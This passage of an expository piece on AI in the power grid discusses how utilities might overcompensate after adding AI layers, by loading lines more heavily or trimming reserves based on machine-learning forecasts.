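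Overcompensation gets the least attention. PSRC's criteria for accepting AI in the field cover planning, communication, gradual introduction, changes to working practices, risk testing and redundancy, but not how heavily a utility may load its lines afterwards. A utility could extend NERC's five-year reviews of remedial action schemes to AI layers. It could also calculate its loading limits as if the layers did not exist, but it would then lose the extra capacity that may have been a reason to buy them.

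AI software that only makes forecasts, and operates no equipment, can still lead to overcompensation. Once a year, ERCOT sets the reserves that power stations and batteries must keep ready. It suggests that machine learning could forecast the need more closely, since the annual figure may sometimes be too low. The same forecast would also show when the figure was too high. If operators responded by keeping less in reserve on days that looked calm, a wrong forecast would leave the grid short of reserves.
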